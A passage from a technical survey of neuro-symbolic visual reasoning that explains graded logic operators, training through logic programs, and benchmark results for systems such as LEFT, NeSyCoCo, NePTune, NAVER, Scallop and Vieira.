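The three objects then get 1, 0.94 and 0. However, the best candidate always gets 1, even if its original score was 0.05, so the rescaled score no longer shows that the scene may contain no cube.

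Sums have a different problem, which is that many low scores can add up to an extra object. Suppose two objects score 0.95 and 0.90 for "cube" and ten others score 0.10 each. The sum is 2.85, which rounds to three, although only two objects look like cubes. Hsu and colleagues compare the sum s with a number n using the formula σ(8 × (0.25 − |s − n|)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The formula gives a score of 0.69 to "there are three cubes" and 0.008 to "there are two cubes".

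If a score of 0.10 meant a one-in-ten chance that the object was a cube, three would be a sensible answer. With independent errors, the probability of exactly three cubes would be about 36%, and of exactly two about 35%. The count goes wrong when the network gives 0.10 to objects that are plainly not cubes. Training on counting questions can push such scores towards 0. In Kamali and Kordjamshidi's tests, two graded systems trained on CLEVR answered 99.0% and 99.8% of its counting questions correctly.

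### Learning "red" from right and wrong answers

Graded operators, like the probability sums added to VisProg, let a system learn from final answers. With a cutoff at 0.5, raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect, so the system can't learn that the change was an improvement.

Suppose the question is "Is there a red sphere?" and the right answer is "yes". The best candidate scores 0.3 for "red" and 0.9 for "sphere". With a product, the answer's score is 0.27, and the system wrongly answers "no". Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the right answer's score rises. A common choice is

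L = −ln(0.3 × 0.9) = −ln 0.3 − ln 0.9 ≈ 1.31.

Each score a comes from a logit z through a = σ(z). The derivative of −ln a with respect to z is −(1 − a), so the gradient is −0.7 for "red" and −0.1 for "sphere". Both are negative, so raising either logit would reduce the loss. Training therefore adjusts the network for "red" to give this object a higher score, and adjusts the network for "sphere" much less. The system learns this without a label for the object's colour. If the right answer had been "no", both gradients would have been positive, and training would have lowered the scores.

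If the program uses min instead of the product, only the smaller score affects the result, so "red" gets a gradient and "sphere" gets none. Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi give this as one reason for using products.

Training on a single answer can also reinforce a mistake. If the real red sphere is another object, with low scores, the gradient raises the score for "red" on the wrong object. Only other questions about other pictures can correct this. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) says that systems of this kind usually learn from the final answer alone. One of its examples is a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits from only their sums.

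### The Concept Learner

Mao and colleagues showed in 2019 that this could work for CLEVR. Their Concept Learner represents each concept as a vector. A trained function for colour maps an object's features into a space of colours, and the object's score for "red" depends on how closely the result aligns with the vector for "red".

A recurrent network, not a language model, writes each program from a fixed list of operations, as in the 2017 system by Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues. Gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of an operation, so the network learns by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer.

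A wrong program can also receive the reward. If the same red object is to the left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that refers to the cube instead of the sphere still gives the right answer, but it will fail on other pictures. Mao and colleagues give less weight to programs to which the network already assigns a low probability, so these accidental successes have less and less influence.

The order of the training questions matters. Training starts with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, moves on to relations, and ends with the full set of questions. When Mao and colleagues trained without gradually increasing the number of objects, the vision module's performance stayed near random guessing. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) compares this order with how people learn words and visual concepts together.

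The Concept Learner scored 98.9% when trained on a tenth of CLEVR's images. Two neural systems, MAC and TbD, scored 67.3% and 54.2% with the same share, although both reached about 99% with all the images. However, the Concept Learner's detector was trained on 4,000 CLEVR images with annotated boxes.

The formulas have no weights to train, so they apply equally well to larger scenes. The Concept Learner learned its concepts from scenes with fewer than six objects and from shorter questions, then scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of every size. TbD dropped from 98.8% to 91.9%. In this test, the part of each system that writes programs had already been trained on the full range of questions.

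### Differentiable first-order logic on photographs

Amizadeh and colleagues applied graded logic to GQA in 2020, also without a language model. They translated the correct program that GQA provides for each question into operations such as "filter" and "relate", which have exact equivalents in first-order logic. For an open question such as "What colour is the chair?", their system scores one yes-or-no formula for each possible colour and returns the colour with the highest score.

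The formulas answered 96% of the validation questions correctly when their scores came from GQA's human-annotated scene graphs. Nearly all the errors that Amizadeh and colleagues inspected came from mistakes in the annotations. Accuracy was 51.86% on the test-dev set when the scores were learned from an object detector's features. The two sets of questions differ, but perception must account for most of the 44-point gap. Accuracy fell slightly, to 51.45%, when a trained translation network wrote the programs.

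LXMERT, a neural model that answers without a program, scored 61.07% using the same detector features. Amizadeh and colleagues suggest that it can compensate for unclear visual evidence with knowledge from its much larger training set. They therefore added a second network that takes the question's list of predicates as input and raises or lowers the scores after each operation. For example, if the detector features often fail to show that a chair is broken, the network can learn to raise the scores for "broken wooden chair".

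This correction raised overall accuracy to 54.76%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 64.65% to 71.99%, while accuracy on open questions stayed at 41.22%. But the error rate also rose, from 2.39% to 6.32%, on questions that the detector features alone had been sufficient to answer.

### LEFT: a language model names the concepts

The Concept Learner and the system by Amizadeh and colleagues use a fixed vocabulary. In LEFT, a 2023 system by Hsu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rewords the question in simpler terms, then writes a logical formula and chooses the names of its predicates. If the formula contains `beside(x, y)`, LEFT creates a small network for "beside" that takes the features of two objects, and trains it through the operators. The list of concepts therefore comes from the questions in the training data.

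LEFT computes with logits throughout, so "not" changes the sign and the cutoff is 0 instead of 0.5. The proof about cutoffs still holds for its min, max and "not".

On CLEVR, LEFT scored 99.6%. With a tenth of the training data it scored 94.1%, compared with 98.9% for the Concept Learner. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to rules built into the older system, which assign each concept to one attribute, such as colour, and allow an object only one colour. LEFT has to learn from the data that a red object isn't blue.

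In return, LEFT can combine its concepts to do tasks it never trained on. The table gives LEFT's accuracy, in percent, on the three harder CLEVR tasks without further training.

| Author of the program | CLEVR-Ref | CLEVR-Puzzles | CLEVR-RPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program supplied | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 75 | 87 |

The top row shows that the concepts LEFT learned from ordinary questions also work in much longer formulas. The drop in the second row comes from translation. LEFT can detect a syntax error and ask for another program, but it cannot recover from a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

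### NeSyCoCo: one network for all the words

LEFT has a separate network for each predicate, so training on "front" does not help it with "in front of". Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi built NeSyCoCo on LEFT to address this. It uses a single network for all predicates. The network receives the object's features and a word vector for the predicate, which is a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. It can then apply what it learned from similar words to a word that never occurred in training.

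The language model, LLaMA 3.1 70B, writes logic similar to what GPT-3.5 writes for LEFT. For example, "Point to the blue square" becomes `point(lambda x: blue(x) and square(x))`. The prompt also includes a grammatical analysis of how the words in the question depend on each other.

NeSyCoCo also changes the operators. LEFT's logits have no fixed range, and Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi found that the typical range differs from one concept to another. When min takes the lower of the logits for "red" and "rubber", the concept with generally lower logits can decide the result regardless of what the object looks like. NeSyCoCo converts every logit into a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores.

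They tested these changes on ReaSCAN, a dataset of commands about objects on a grid, whose test set contains combinations missing from the training data. LEFT with the improved prompt averaged 92.5%. The new operators raised this to 96.5%, and the word vectors to 97.5%. Each version learned its concepts with its own formulas, so the gain from the operators includes their effect on training.

A system that learns from answers can't separate two properties that always occur together in its training pictures. On the CLEVR variant that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test, LEFT dropped from 99.5% to 76.2% and NeSyCoCo from 99.6% to 78.8%. MDETR, a neural system without programs, also dropped to 76.2%. The Concept Learner still scored 98.9%, but for this test its colour and shape functions had been trained beforehand and frozen.

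### Words and operations outside the training set

Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured an accuracy of 99.50% for LEFT and 99.68% for NeSyCoCo on CLEVR. On CLEVR-Humans, they measured 56.69% for LEFT and 56.12% for NeSyCoCo, both below the 67.8% that NS-VQA reached in 2018.

Vocabulary is part of the explanation. In another test, Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi replaced the predicates in CLEVR programs with similar words that the systems had not learned. With one word replaced, NeSyCoCo scored 92.1% and LEFT 81.9%. With all the listed words replaced, they scored 73.4% and 49.5%.

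How well NeSyCoCo handles a new word depends on the word. Across the CLEVR validation images, its scores for "huge" and "large" had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was −0.02 for "ball" and "sphere" and 0.06 for "box" and "cube", so its scores for "ball" and "box" were useless. People describing CLEVR scenes are likely to use both words. The language model can avoid the problem by writing `sphere` when the question has "ball", and Hsu and colleagues instruct it to make such substitutions where reasonable. But no substitute exists for a concept that CLEVR's questions never involve, such as the reflection of one object in another.

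Some questions need an operation that the logic lacks. For example, NeSyCoCo fails on a question about the distinct shapes in a scene because its `count` adds up objects rather than shape categories.

Hsu and colleagues reported a much better result for LEFT on CLEVR-Humans than Kamali and Kordjamshidi did. LEFT answered 69.8% of all questions correctly, and 78.8% of those whose programs ran, which implies that about 11% of the programs didn't run. Hsu and colleagues trained LEFT on CLEVR-Humans, so words that appear only in human-written questions had their own networks. Kamali and Kordjamshidi may have reused concepts learned from CLEVR's generated questions, which would explain much of the 13-point difference. MDETR scored higher than LEFT, at 81.7%.

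### Having a VLM propose the rule

LEFT and NeSyCoCo need a new formula for each question. In *Think-Verify-Revise*, Afshari, Basci and colleagues (2026) instead have a VLM look for one general rule and test it with a logic tensor network. The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) lists logic tensor networks among the methods that express first-order logic as arithmetic on arrays, so that gradients can pass through the logic into the vision network.

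The task is to judge whether a 4×4 Sudoku board is valid. Each cell holds a small picture instead of a number. Depending on the version, the pictures show handwritten digits, letters, Japanese characters or items of clothing. The procedure has three steps:

1. The VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, receives three labelled example boards and writes a rule. It can use only five predicates: same row, same column, same block, same location and same value.
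2. The system converts the rule into a graded formula. An image network then trains through the formula, using only labels for whole boards.
3. If the result is good enough, the search ends. Otherwise the VLM receives its earlier rules with their scores or syntax errors and tries again, up to 20 times.

"Good enough" means an AUC of at least 0.95, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid board gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. The VLM found the correct rule for digits on attempt 19, for letters on attempt 13 and for Japanese characters on attempt 9. The wording varied, but each version was equivalent to saying that no two cells in the same row, column or block have the same value. For clothing, it found only part of the rule in 20 attempts. The reported AUC for letters was 0.90, below the stated threshold.

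This is limited evidence that the VLM can discover rules from images. Sudoku is a famous puzzle, and the five predicates nearly spell out its rule. The loop also uses test data to decide when to stop, and Afshari and colleagues had used a handwritten version of the correct rule to help choose the image network's design.

Their formula for "every" is a kind of average:

1 − ((1/n) × Σ (1 − a(i))ᵖ)^(1/p)

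With min, one clear violation would bring a board's score close to 0, but the average reduces its effect. A 4×4 board has 256 ordered pairs of cells, and one clash violates two of them. With p = 2 and perfect scores for the other pairs, the board gets 1 − √(2/256) ≈ 0.91, so a cutoff of 0.5 would accept it as valid. AUC isn't affected, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a valid board would score higher, at 1.

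Afshari and colleagues then used the rule found for digits on ten further sets of boards for each type of picture. The average AUC on letters was 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for three earlier logic tensor networks with an equivalent rule. Afshari and colleagues had searched more widely for a good image network, but they attribute the gain on letters mainly to a different way of scoring "same value". The earlier systems predicted the letter in each cell and compared the predictions. The new one compares the two pictures' feature vectors directly, so it can match two pictures of the same letter without identifying it.

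## Systems that combine Python control flow with logic

A graded formula keeps every candidate object until the end, but it can't loop, store text or choose its next step based on an earlier result. Python can do all of these, but generated Python tends to select one object early. Several systems therefore use both. In NePTune, Python runs the program, and logic only combines scores. In NAVER, a logic program picks the target object, and a fixed controller determines when to run that program, check its result or try again. In Vieira, the whole application is a logic program that calls neural models when a rule needs a fact.

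### NePTune: graded scores in Python expressions

In the NePTune system that Kamali and Kordjamshidi built, a language model writes a Python program and a list of object names for the detector. The program gets most of its facts from a function called `score`, which puts a yes-or-no question to a VLM. The argument `num_objects` sets the shape of the result:

- With 0, the question is about the whole image, such as whether the photo was taken indoors, and the result is one number.
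- With 1, the result is a list with a score for each of the N boxes.
- With 2, the result is an N×N table with a score for each ordered pair.

NePTune wraps these results in Python objects that redefine `&` and `|`. The expression `brown & dog` gives each box the lower of its `brown` and `dog` scores, using one of the graded operators from the previous section. Assignments, `if` and `for` remain ordinary Python.

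One of the programs that Kamali and Kordjamshidi print looks for an adult giraffe licking a baby giraffe. It contains a mistake. With shorter names and questions, it reads:

```
adult   = score("Is the red box an adult giraffe?", num_objects=1)
baby    = score("Is the green box a baby giraffe?", num_objects=2)
licking = score("Is red licking green?", num_objects=2)
result  = adult("x1") & baby("x2") & licking("x1", "x2")
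return result.iota("x1")
```

Suppose the detector finds three boxes: an adult giraffe, a baby, and a second adult standing apart. The scores are invented.

1. The first line returns a list of three scores, say 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90.
2. The second line should also return a list, say 0.05, 0.90 and 0.10. But the language model wrote `num_objects=2`, so the result is a 3×3 table.
3. The third line correctly returns a 3×3 table, because licking involves two animals. Box 1 licking box 2 scores 0.80, box 3 licking box 2 scores 0.15, and every other pair scores 0.05.
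4. The fourth line uses `x1` for the animal that licks and `x2` for the one it licks. Here `baby("x2")` supplies one name for a table with two dimensions. The shapes don't match, and execution stops.
5. The last line never runs. It would have used `iota`, the operator for "the object that", to pick the best match for `x1`.

With `num_objects=1` in the second line, the fourth line would score the pair (1, 2) at min(0.95, 0.90, 0.80) = 0.80 and the pair (3, 2) at 0.15. No other pair would score above 0.05, so `iota` would return box 1. NePTune's rule for combining a property with a relation uses a sum of products instead of a minimum, but box 1 still scores highest. The second adult remains a candidate until the last line.

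The second line also mistakenly refers to "the green box", although a question about one object comes with only a red box drawn on the image. This wouldn't stop the program, because the VLM would still return a score. Kamali and Kordjamshidi say that simple text matching can correct some of these colour errors, but that a table of the wrong shape requires a new program.

### Counting distinct shapes

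The question "How many different shapes are there?" is awkward to express in first-order logic. Given a predicate same_shape(x, y), a formula can express that there are at least three shapes by requiring three objects, no two of which have the same shape. For n shapes, the formula needs n objects and n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The program would have to try a separate formula for each possible answer and return the largest n for which the formula is true.

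If the designer knows all the possible shapes, as in CLEVR, the program can instead check for a cube, a sphere and a cylinder and add up the results. Photographs offer no such complete list. In Python, using NePTune's `query` function, which returns the VLM's answer as text, a short loop is enough:

```
shapes = set()
for i in range(number_of_boxes):
    shapes.add(query("What shape is the object in the red box?", i))
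return len(shapes)
```

A Python set keeps only one copy of each string, so four cubes and two spheres give a count of 2. Kamali and Kordjamshidi took a question about distinct shapes from CLEVR-Humans. NePTune answered it correctly, while ViperGPT picked the wrong reference object. The loop depends on consistent wording, because the set counts two shapes if the VLM calls one cube a "cube" and another a "box".

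The loop also blocks gradients, as a cutoff does, because `query` returns only the VLM's preferred word. A slight change to the model's weights usually leaves that word and the count unchanged. An `if` blocks gradients to the score that determined the choice of branch, though they can still reach the scores used inside that branch.

*Dolphin* (2024) describes a framework that allows arbitrary Python functions without losing the gradients. It separates the symbols, such as "cube", from their tags, which are usually probabilities. Python works on the symbols, while the machine-learning library PyTorch computes with the tags and tracks the gradients. Suppose one object is certainly a cube, and another is a cube with probability 0.55 and otherwise a cylinder. A program that counts distinct shapes could then return 1 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.45. Small changes in the vision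 model change both probabilities.

The drawback is that the program has to follow several possibilities at once. If ten objects can each have one of three shapes, there are 59,049 combinations of labels. A program that merges identical sets of shapes as it runs needs to keep at most seven sets, because three shapes can form only seven non-empty sets.

### Fine-tuning a VLM through the program

If a NePTune program uses only `score` and the graded operators, its final result can train the VLM, much as final answers trained the Concept Learner. For a referring expression, training needs only the correct box as a label, and the gradient reaches the VLM through its logits for "Yes" and "No".

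Kamali and Kordjamshidi tried this on Ref-GTA, the set of video-game images, with a one-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 and 1,000 training examples. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the VLM to output the box directly. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes.

| Use of InternVL2.5-1B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly for the box | 1.64 | 32.61 |
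| Inside NePTune | 34.92 | 69.90 |

After fine-tuning, the small model in NePTune did as well as the 8B version in NePTune without fine-tuning, which scored 69.69%. Fine-tuning through the program added 35 points and ordinary fine-tuning added 31, so most of NePTune's final 37-point lead came from the 33-point lead it had before fine-tuning.

The two versions of the task also differ, because the VLM has to write a box's coordinates when asked directly, while in NePTune it only judges boxes proposed by Grounding DINO. The experiment therefore shows that training on final answers through a program can improve a VLM's individual judgements, but it doesn't isolate how much the program itself helps training.

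NePTune's accuracy before fine-tuning is uncertain too. An appendix to the paper gives 56.49% for NePTune before fine-tuning and 4.19% for the VLM after ordinary fine-tuning, and both figures differ from the main results without explanation. If 56.49% is correct, fine-tuning through the program added about 13 points. On the photographs of Ref-Adv, fine-tuning through the program raised NePTune's accuracy with the same small model from 60.69% to 68.06%.

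### NAVER: a controller around a logic program

Cai, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *NAVER*, divide the work differently. Their system finds the object that a phrase describes, and the language model writes only one logical rule for each phrase. A finite-state controller, which has a fixed list of states and fixed conditions for moving between them, handles the rest:

1. **Perception.** A VLM writes a caption for the image. A language model uses the caption and the phrase to list relevant kinds of object, and a detector looks for them. If it finds fewer than two objects, the controller skips the logic and goes straight to the final check. If it finds none, the system gives the detector the whole phrase and uses the resulting box as a fallback.
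2. **Logic generation.** Each detected object becomes a fact with a probability. The language model writes a rule for the target, and the system extracts the properties and relations that the rule mentions. Only then does it ask the vision models to score them. If the code has an error, the language model tries again.
3. **Logic reasoning.** The logic program ranks the candidates by probability. If there are none, the controller goes back to logic generation.
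4. **Answering.** A VLM looks at the image with the best candidate marked and judges whether it fits the phrase. If the reply is "No", the next candidate gets its turn. When none are left, the controller goes back to perception.
5. **Return target.** The system outputs the accepted box.

The rule is written in ProbLog, which extends the logic-programming language Prolog with probabilistic facts. For example, the fact `0.5::heads` is true with probability 0.5. The Association for Logic Programming's *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming* defines the probability of a query as the total probability of the worlds, or combinations of true and false facts, in which the query is true.

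Take the phrase "the person on the left in a blue shirt". In simplified notation, with invented probabilities, the program for one candidate could be:

```
0.90::person(p1).
0.85::blue_shirt(p1).
0.60::left_of(p1, p2).
0.50::left_of(p1, car).
target(X) :- person(X), blue_shirt(X), left_of(X, _).
query(target(p1)).
```

The underscore means "anything", so p1 can satisfy the last condition by being to the left of either p2 or the car. The probability that at least one of these holds is 1 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. The query's probability is therefore 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612.

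The two proofs that p1 is the target have probabilities of 0.459 and 0.3825. Combining them as if they were independent gives 0.666, which is too high because both proofs rely on the same facts about p1 being a person in a blue shirt. ProbLog avoids this error by summing the probabilities of the possible worlds in which p1 is the target.

Four uncertain facts have 16 possible worlds, and each additional fact doubles that number. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (2013) avoids listing them all by converting the program into a Boolean formula, for which efficient counting methods exist. NAVER speeds up the computation by translating its ProbLog code into Scallop, a faster language.

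### How much of NAVER's accuracy comes from logic

With Florence-2 as its detector, NAVER found the right box for 96.2% of the phrases in one of RefCOCO's test sets and 75.4% of those in Ref-Adv. Florence-2 alone scored 95.1% and 71.8%, and its training data included RefCOCO. With the older detector GLIP, NAVER scored 70.1% on RefCOCO, while ViperGPT scored 62.6% with the same vision and language models.

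Cai and colleagues also tested the system with parts of it switched off, and the table gives the accuracy in percent. "Steps back" means the controller's retries and returns to earlier states, and "final check" means the VLM's evaluation of the chosen box.

| Parts in use | RefCOCO | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 51.7 | 34.1 |
| Final check | 57.4 | 34.3 |
| Logic | 57.8 | 36.4 |
| Steps back | 68.5 | 64.7 |
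| Logic and final check | 78.1 | 43.6 |
| Logic and steps back | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| All three | 96.2 | 75.4 |

On Ref-Adv, logic alone added 2.3 points to the bare system, while the steps back added 30.6. With the steps back in place, logic added another 5 points. The table has no row for a system with the steps back and a final check but no logic, so it doesn't show how much the complete system would lose without its logic program.

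The retry figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the supplement to *NAVER* (2025), about 10% of the RefCOCO examples need self-correction. One retry resolves 68% of these, and six retries, the maximum allowed, resolve 96%. Removing retries should therefore lower accuracy on RefCOCO by at most about 10 points, but it lowered it by 18. Switching them off may have changed something else as well.

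Results on Ref-Adv vary widely between studies. The supplement reports 87.3% for NAVER with Grounding DINO as its detector, while Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured 65.13% with a detector also called Grounding DINO. The two studies may have used different versions of the detector, since their scores for Grounding DINO alone also differ (78.0% and 60.85%).

Accuracy also depends on the initial list of objects. In the supplement's tests, it fell by 4.6 points on RefCOCO and 9.8 on Ref-Adv when a VLM named the relevant kinds of object directly, without the caption and the language model.

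In Cai and colleagues' tests, the controller kept crashes to 0.3% of runs on RefCOCOg. These happened mainly because the language model's content filter rejected harmless phrases such as "man cut off", which described a man only partly in the picture. NAVER took about six seconds per example, compared with two for ViperGPT.

*VIRO* (2026), which describes a later system for the same task, argues that NAVER's check comes too late. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, the error can affect every step before the VLM sees the chosen box. VIRO's programs use only predefined operations that the system can verify, because a language model writing free-form Python may write the checks incorrectly or omit them.

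### Scallop: gradients through logical rules

NAVER runs its logic in Scallop (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), a general-purpose language for connecting neural networks to rules. Scallop is based on Datalog, a logic language in which each relation is like a database table. A neural network supplies facts with probabilities, and Scallop computes the probability of each result and the gradient of that probability.

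To save time, Scallop can keep only the k most probable proofs of each result. In the blue-shirt example, k = 1 keeps the proof that uses p2 and gives 0.459, while k = 2 keeps both and gives the exact value of 0.612. Li, Huang and Naik found that k = 1, the default, works best for many applications.

One test of Scallop used a small maze game in which the player must reach a flag without meeting an enemy. An image network identified what was in each cell, and Scallop rules defined a safe path. This system won 99.4% of games after training on 50 games. A neural network that learned to choose moves directly from the images won 84.9% after training on 50,000. The rules gave the first system a large advantage, because it only had to learn to recognise the player, the flag and the enemies.

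### Vieira: logic rules that call vision models

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Programming with Foundation Models*, extended Scallop into Vieira, whose rules can call large pretrained models as if they were predicates. A program for "Is there a yellow cube?" could look like this in a shortened form of its notation:

```
@clip(["cube", "sphere", "cylinder"])
type shape_of(bound crop: Tensor, s: String)

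@clip(["yellow", "red", "blue"])
type colour_of(bound crop: Tensor, c: String)

rel yellow_cube(o) = object(o, crop)
    and shape_of(crop, "cube") and colour_of(crop, "yellow")
rel answer(b) = b := exists(o: yellow_cube(o))
```

The first two declarations connect predicates to CLIP. The word `bound` marks the input, here a crop of the image, and CLIP returns the possible labels with their probabilities. The first rule defines a yellow cube, and the last checks whether one exists. Vieira stores each model's results, so it doesn't have to classify the same crop twice.

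In the CLEVR experiments, GPT-4 only translated each question into a fixed query language, producing `Exists(FilterColor(FilterShape(Scene(), "cube"), "yellow"))` for this one. The programmers had already written rules like these for every operation, much as the Vienna group wrote a theory for its answer-set programs. The entire CLEVR program has 178 lines, including 45 lines of prompts.

The program also uses rough approximations. OWL-ViT gave very low confidence scores to CLEVR's plain solids, so Li and colleagues replaced all the scores with 1. As a result, the program treats a false detection as an object that is certainly there. It also assigns a probability of 0.9 to an object being "large" if its box exceeds a certain area, although a small object near the camera can have a larger box than a big one at the back.

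Vieira answered 46.3% of 480 CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 24.1% for ViLT alone. NS-VQA reached 99.8% in 2018 with similar operations, but its vision networks were trained on CLEVR images. Most of Vieira's errors therefore probably came from its general-purpose vision models, although GPT-4 may also have mistranslated some questions.

Li and colleagues adapted VisProg's approach for GQA, using GPT-4 to write queries that call OWL-ViT and ViLT. Their system reached 57.9% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for PNP-VQA, an earlier method that also needed no training for the task. They reported 4.9% for ViLT alone, which can't be a fair measure of its ability, because most of the questions call for "yes" or "no" and guessing should do far better. Gupta and Kembhavi had measured 47.8% for ViLT on their own GQA sample. The size of the test is unclear, because the paper gives it as 500 questions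 in one place and 184 in another.

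## Measured differences between the two styles

A controlled comparison of imperative and declarative programs would change only the style and keep the questions, the language model and the vision models the same. Most published comparisons change several of these at once, so a gap between two systems may have little to do with how their programs are written.

### How often the programs run

Kamali and Kordjamshidi had GPT-4o write programs for several systems, using 500 questions from CLEVR-Humans and 500 phrases from Ref-Adv. They counted how many programs ran without a syntax or runtime error, whether or not the answer was right. The table lists these execution success rates and the accuracies they report for the same systems, in percent.

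| System | Language of the programs | CLEVR-Humans: ran | CLEVR-Humans: right | Ref-Adv: ran | Ref-Adv: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | First-order logic | 64.33 | 56.69 | – | – |
| NeSyCoCo | First-order logic | 70.33 | 56.12 | – | – |
| NAVER | ProbLog | – | – | 23.02 | 65.13 |
| ViperGPT | Python | 95.42 | 31.05 | 48.67 | 60.66 |
| NePTune | Python with graded logic | 97.24 | 87.67 | 98.66 | 71.57 |

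Kamali and Kordjamshidi blame the low rates of LEFT, NeSyCoCo and NAVER on the systems' strict, specialized notations, which GPT-4o often got wrong. Public code contains far more Python than ProbLog, so language models have been trained on more of it.

Familiar syntax can't be the whole explanation, because ViperGPT and NePTune both use Python and still differ by 50 points on Ref-Adv. Kamali and Kordjamshidi found that many of ViperGPT's errors came from selecting objects by a fixed index. A line like `find("cup")[0]` stops the program if the detector finds no cup, so the execution success rate partly depends on the detector. A NePTune expression avoids this crash by scoring every box instead of picking one by index.

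The rates also depend on who runs the test. When their developers tested them, about 89% of LEFT's programs ran and NAVER hardly ever crashed. Both systems can request new code after an error, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi may have counted only first attempts. They also built NePTune and helped build NeSyCoCo, so their figures for LEFT, NAVER and ViperGPT are measurements of competing systems.

On Ref-Adv, NAVER and ViperGPT each had an accuracy higher than their execution rate, the share of programs that ran successfully. This would be impossible if both figures came from the same runs and a crashed program counted as a wrong answer, so the accuracy runs probably included retries or a fallback. Even with its final check switched off, NAVER scored 36.45%, well above its execution rate of 23.02%. ViperGPT's accuracy of 60.66% is almost identical to the 60.85% that the detector Grounding DINO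 scored alone, as one would expect if ViperGPT often fell back on the detector's box.

### Programs that run and give wrong answers

About 95% of ViperGPT's programs ran without error on CLEVR-Humans, but it answered only 31% of those questions correctly. On CLEVR itself, it answered 36% correctly. The two CLEVR-Humans rates come from different runs, but if they carry over from one to the other, at least 64% of the questions got a program that ran and returned a wrong answer.

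ViperGPT did worse on CLEVR than its total score suggests. Kamali and Kordjamshidi divide the questions into five categories, three of which have yes-or-no answers. ViperGPT scored between 48.6% and 53.1% on those three, about the same as random guessing. It scored 29.4% on questions about an object's attributes and 21.4% on counting.

LEFT's accuracy divided by its execution success rate is 0.88, compared with 0.33 for ViperGPT. But LEFT's concept networks had been trained on CLEVR images, while ViperGPT used general-purpose vision models that had not. The difference therefore reflects perception at least as much as programming style.

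### The ablation on CLEVR-Humans

Kamali and Kordjamshidi also changed a declarative system into NePTune in two steps and measured the accuracy after each.

| Version | Accuracy on CLEVR-Humans (%) |
|---|---|
| Declarative programs with trained concepts | 56.12 |
| Declarative programs with scores from a VLM | 68.48 |
| The same with imperative reasoning added | 87.67 |

The top figure exactly matches NeSyCoCo's score, so that version is presumably NeSyCoCo. Replacing its trained concepts with scores from InternVL2.5 added 12 points, and Python control flow added another 19. Kamali and Kordjamshidi conclude that imperative reasoning closes a gap left by purely declarative systems.

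The execution success rates allow a different explanation. Suppose that the declarative version with VLM scores ran as often as NeSyCoCo did. Then

declarative: 68.48 / 70.33 ≈ 0.97

hybrid: 87.67 / 97.24 ≈ 0.90

By this estimate, among programs that ran, the declarative ones were right slightly more often than the hybrid ones. The hybrid's whole lead could therefore come from more of its programs running, not from better reasoning.

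This is only suggestive. The execution rates come from GPT-4o, while NePTune's default program generator is DeepSeek-V3, so the accuracy figures may come from a different language model. The programs that fail may also belong to harder questions, which would inflate accuracy on the rest. If both versions were equally accurate on the 70.33% of questions where the logic ran, the hybrid's extra 19.19 points would come from the other 29.67%, and it would have answered about 65% of those correctly. That is well below 97%, which is consistent with those questions being harder.

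A program can also fail because of the limits of its language rather than a careless mistake by the language model. First-order logic has no convenient way to count distinct shapes, so a model may produce an invalid formula because no simple valid one exists. Python would then help because it can express more. NePTune's programs can also use `query` to get an answer in words from the VLM, and the declarative version may have lacked that function. If so, the last step of the ablation added a new way to use the VLM as well as loops and branches.

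Kamali and Kordjamshidi ran NePTune on the three harder CLEVR tasks with both correct and generated programs, which measures more directly how much accuracy is lost in translating questions into programs. The table shows NePTune's accuracy in percent.

| Program | CLEVR-Ref | CLEVR-Puzzles | CLEVR-RPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 65 | 99 |
| Generated | 91 | 60 | 80 |

Generated programs lowered NePTune's score by about 11 points on average, close to the 12 points LEFT lost in its developers' tests. With 100 examples per task and different language models, the difference is too small to favour either style. Writing Python did not prevent mistranslation, at least on these long but regular descriptions.

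### The same rule with more objects

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) gave their system, VLC, the correct rule for each task, so it needed no program generator. A compiler turns the rule into a circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations. A VLM then lists what is in the picture, and the circuit computes the answer from that list.

They used three tasks:

- Addition: the picture shows two handwritten numbers, and the answer is their sum.
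- XOR: the picture shows a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd.
- Same shape, same colour: the picture shows coloured squares, circles and triangles, and the answer is "true" if all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

The rules stay the same while the pictures grow from three objects to five and seven. In the addition task, the objects counted are the digits in each row. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for VLC and four other ways to use the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and omits the results for five objects. Prism has the VLM describe the picture and a language model do the reasoning. Fine-tuning trains the VLM to give final answers, using only pictures with three objects.

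| System | Addition, 3 | Addition, 7 | XOR, 3 | XOR, 7 | Same colour, 3 | Same colour, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 27.0 | 1.9 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| VLM after fine-tuning | 79.7 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 | 30.7 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 42.7 | 96.6 | 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |

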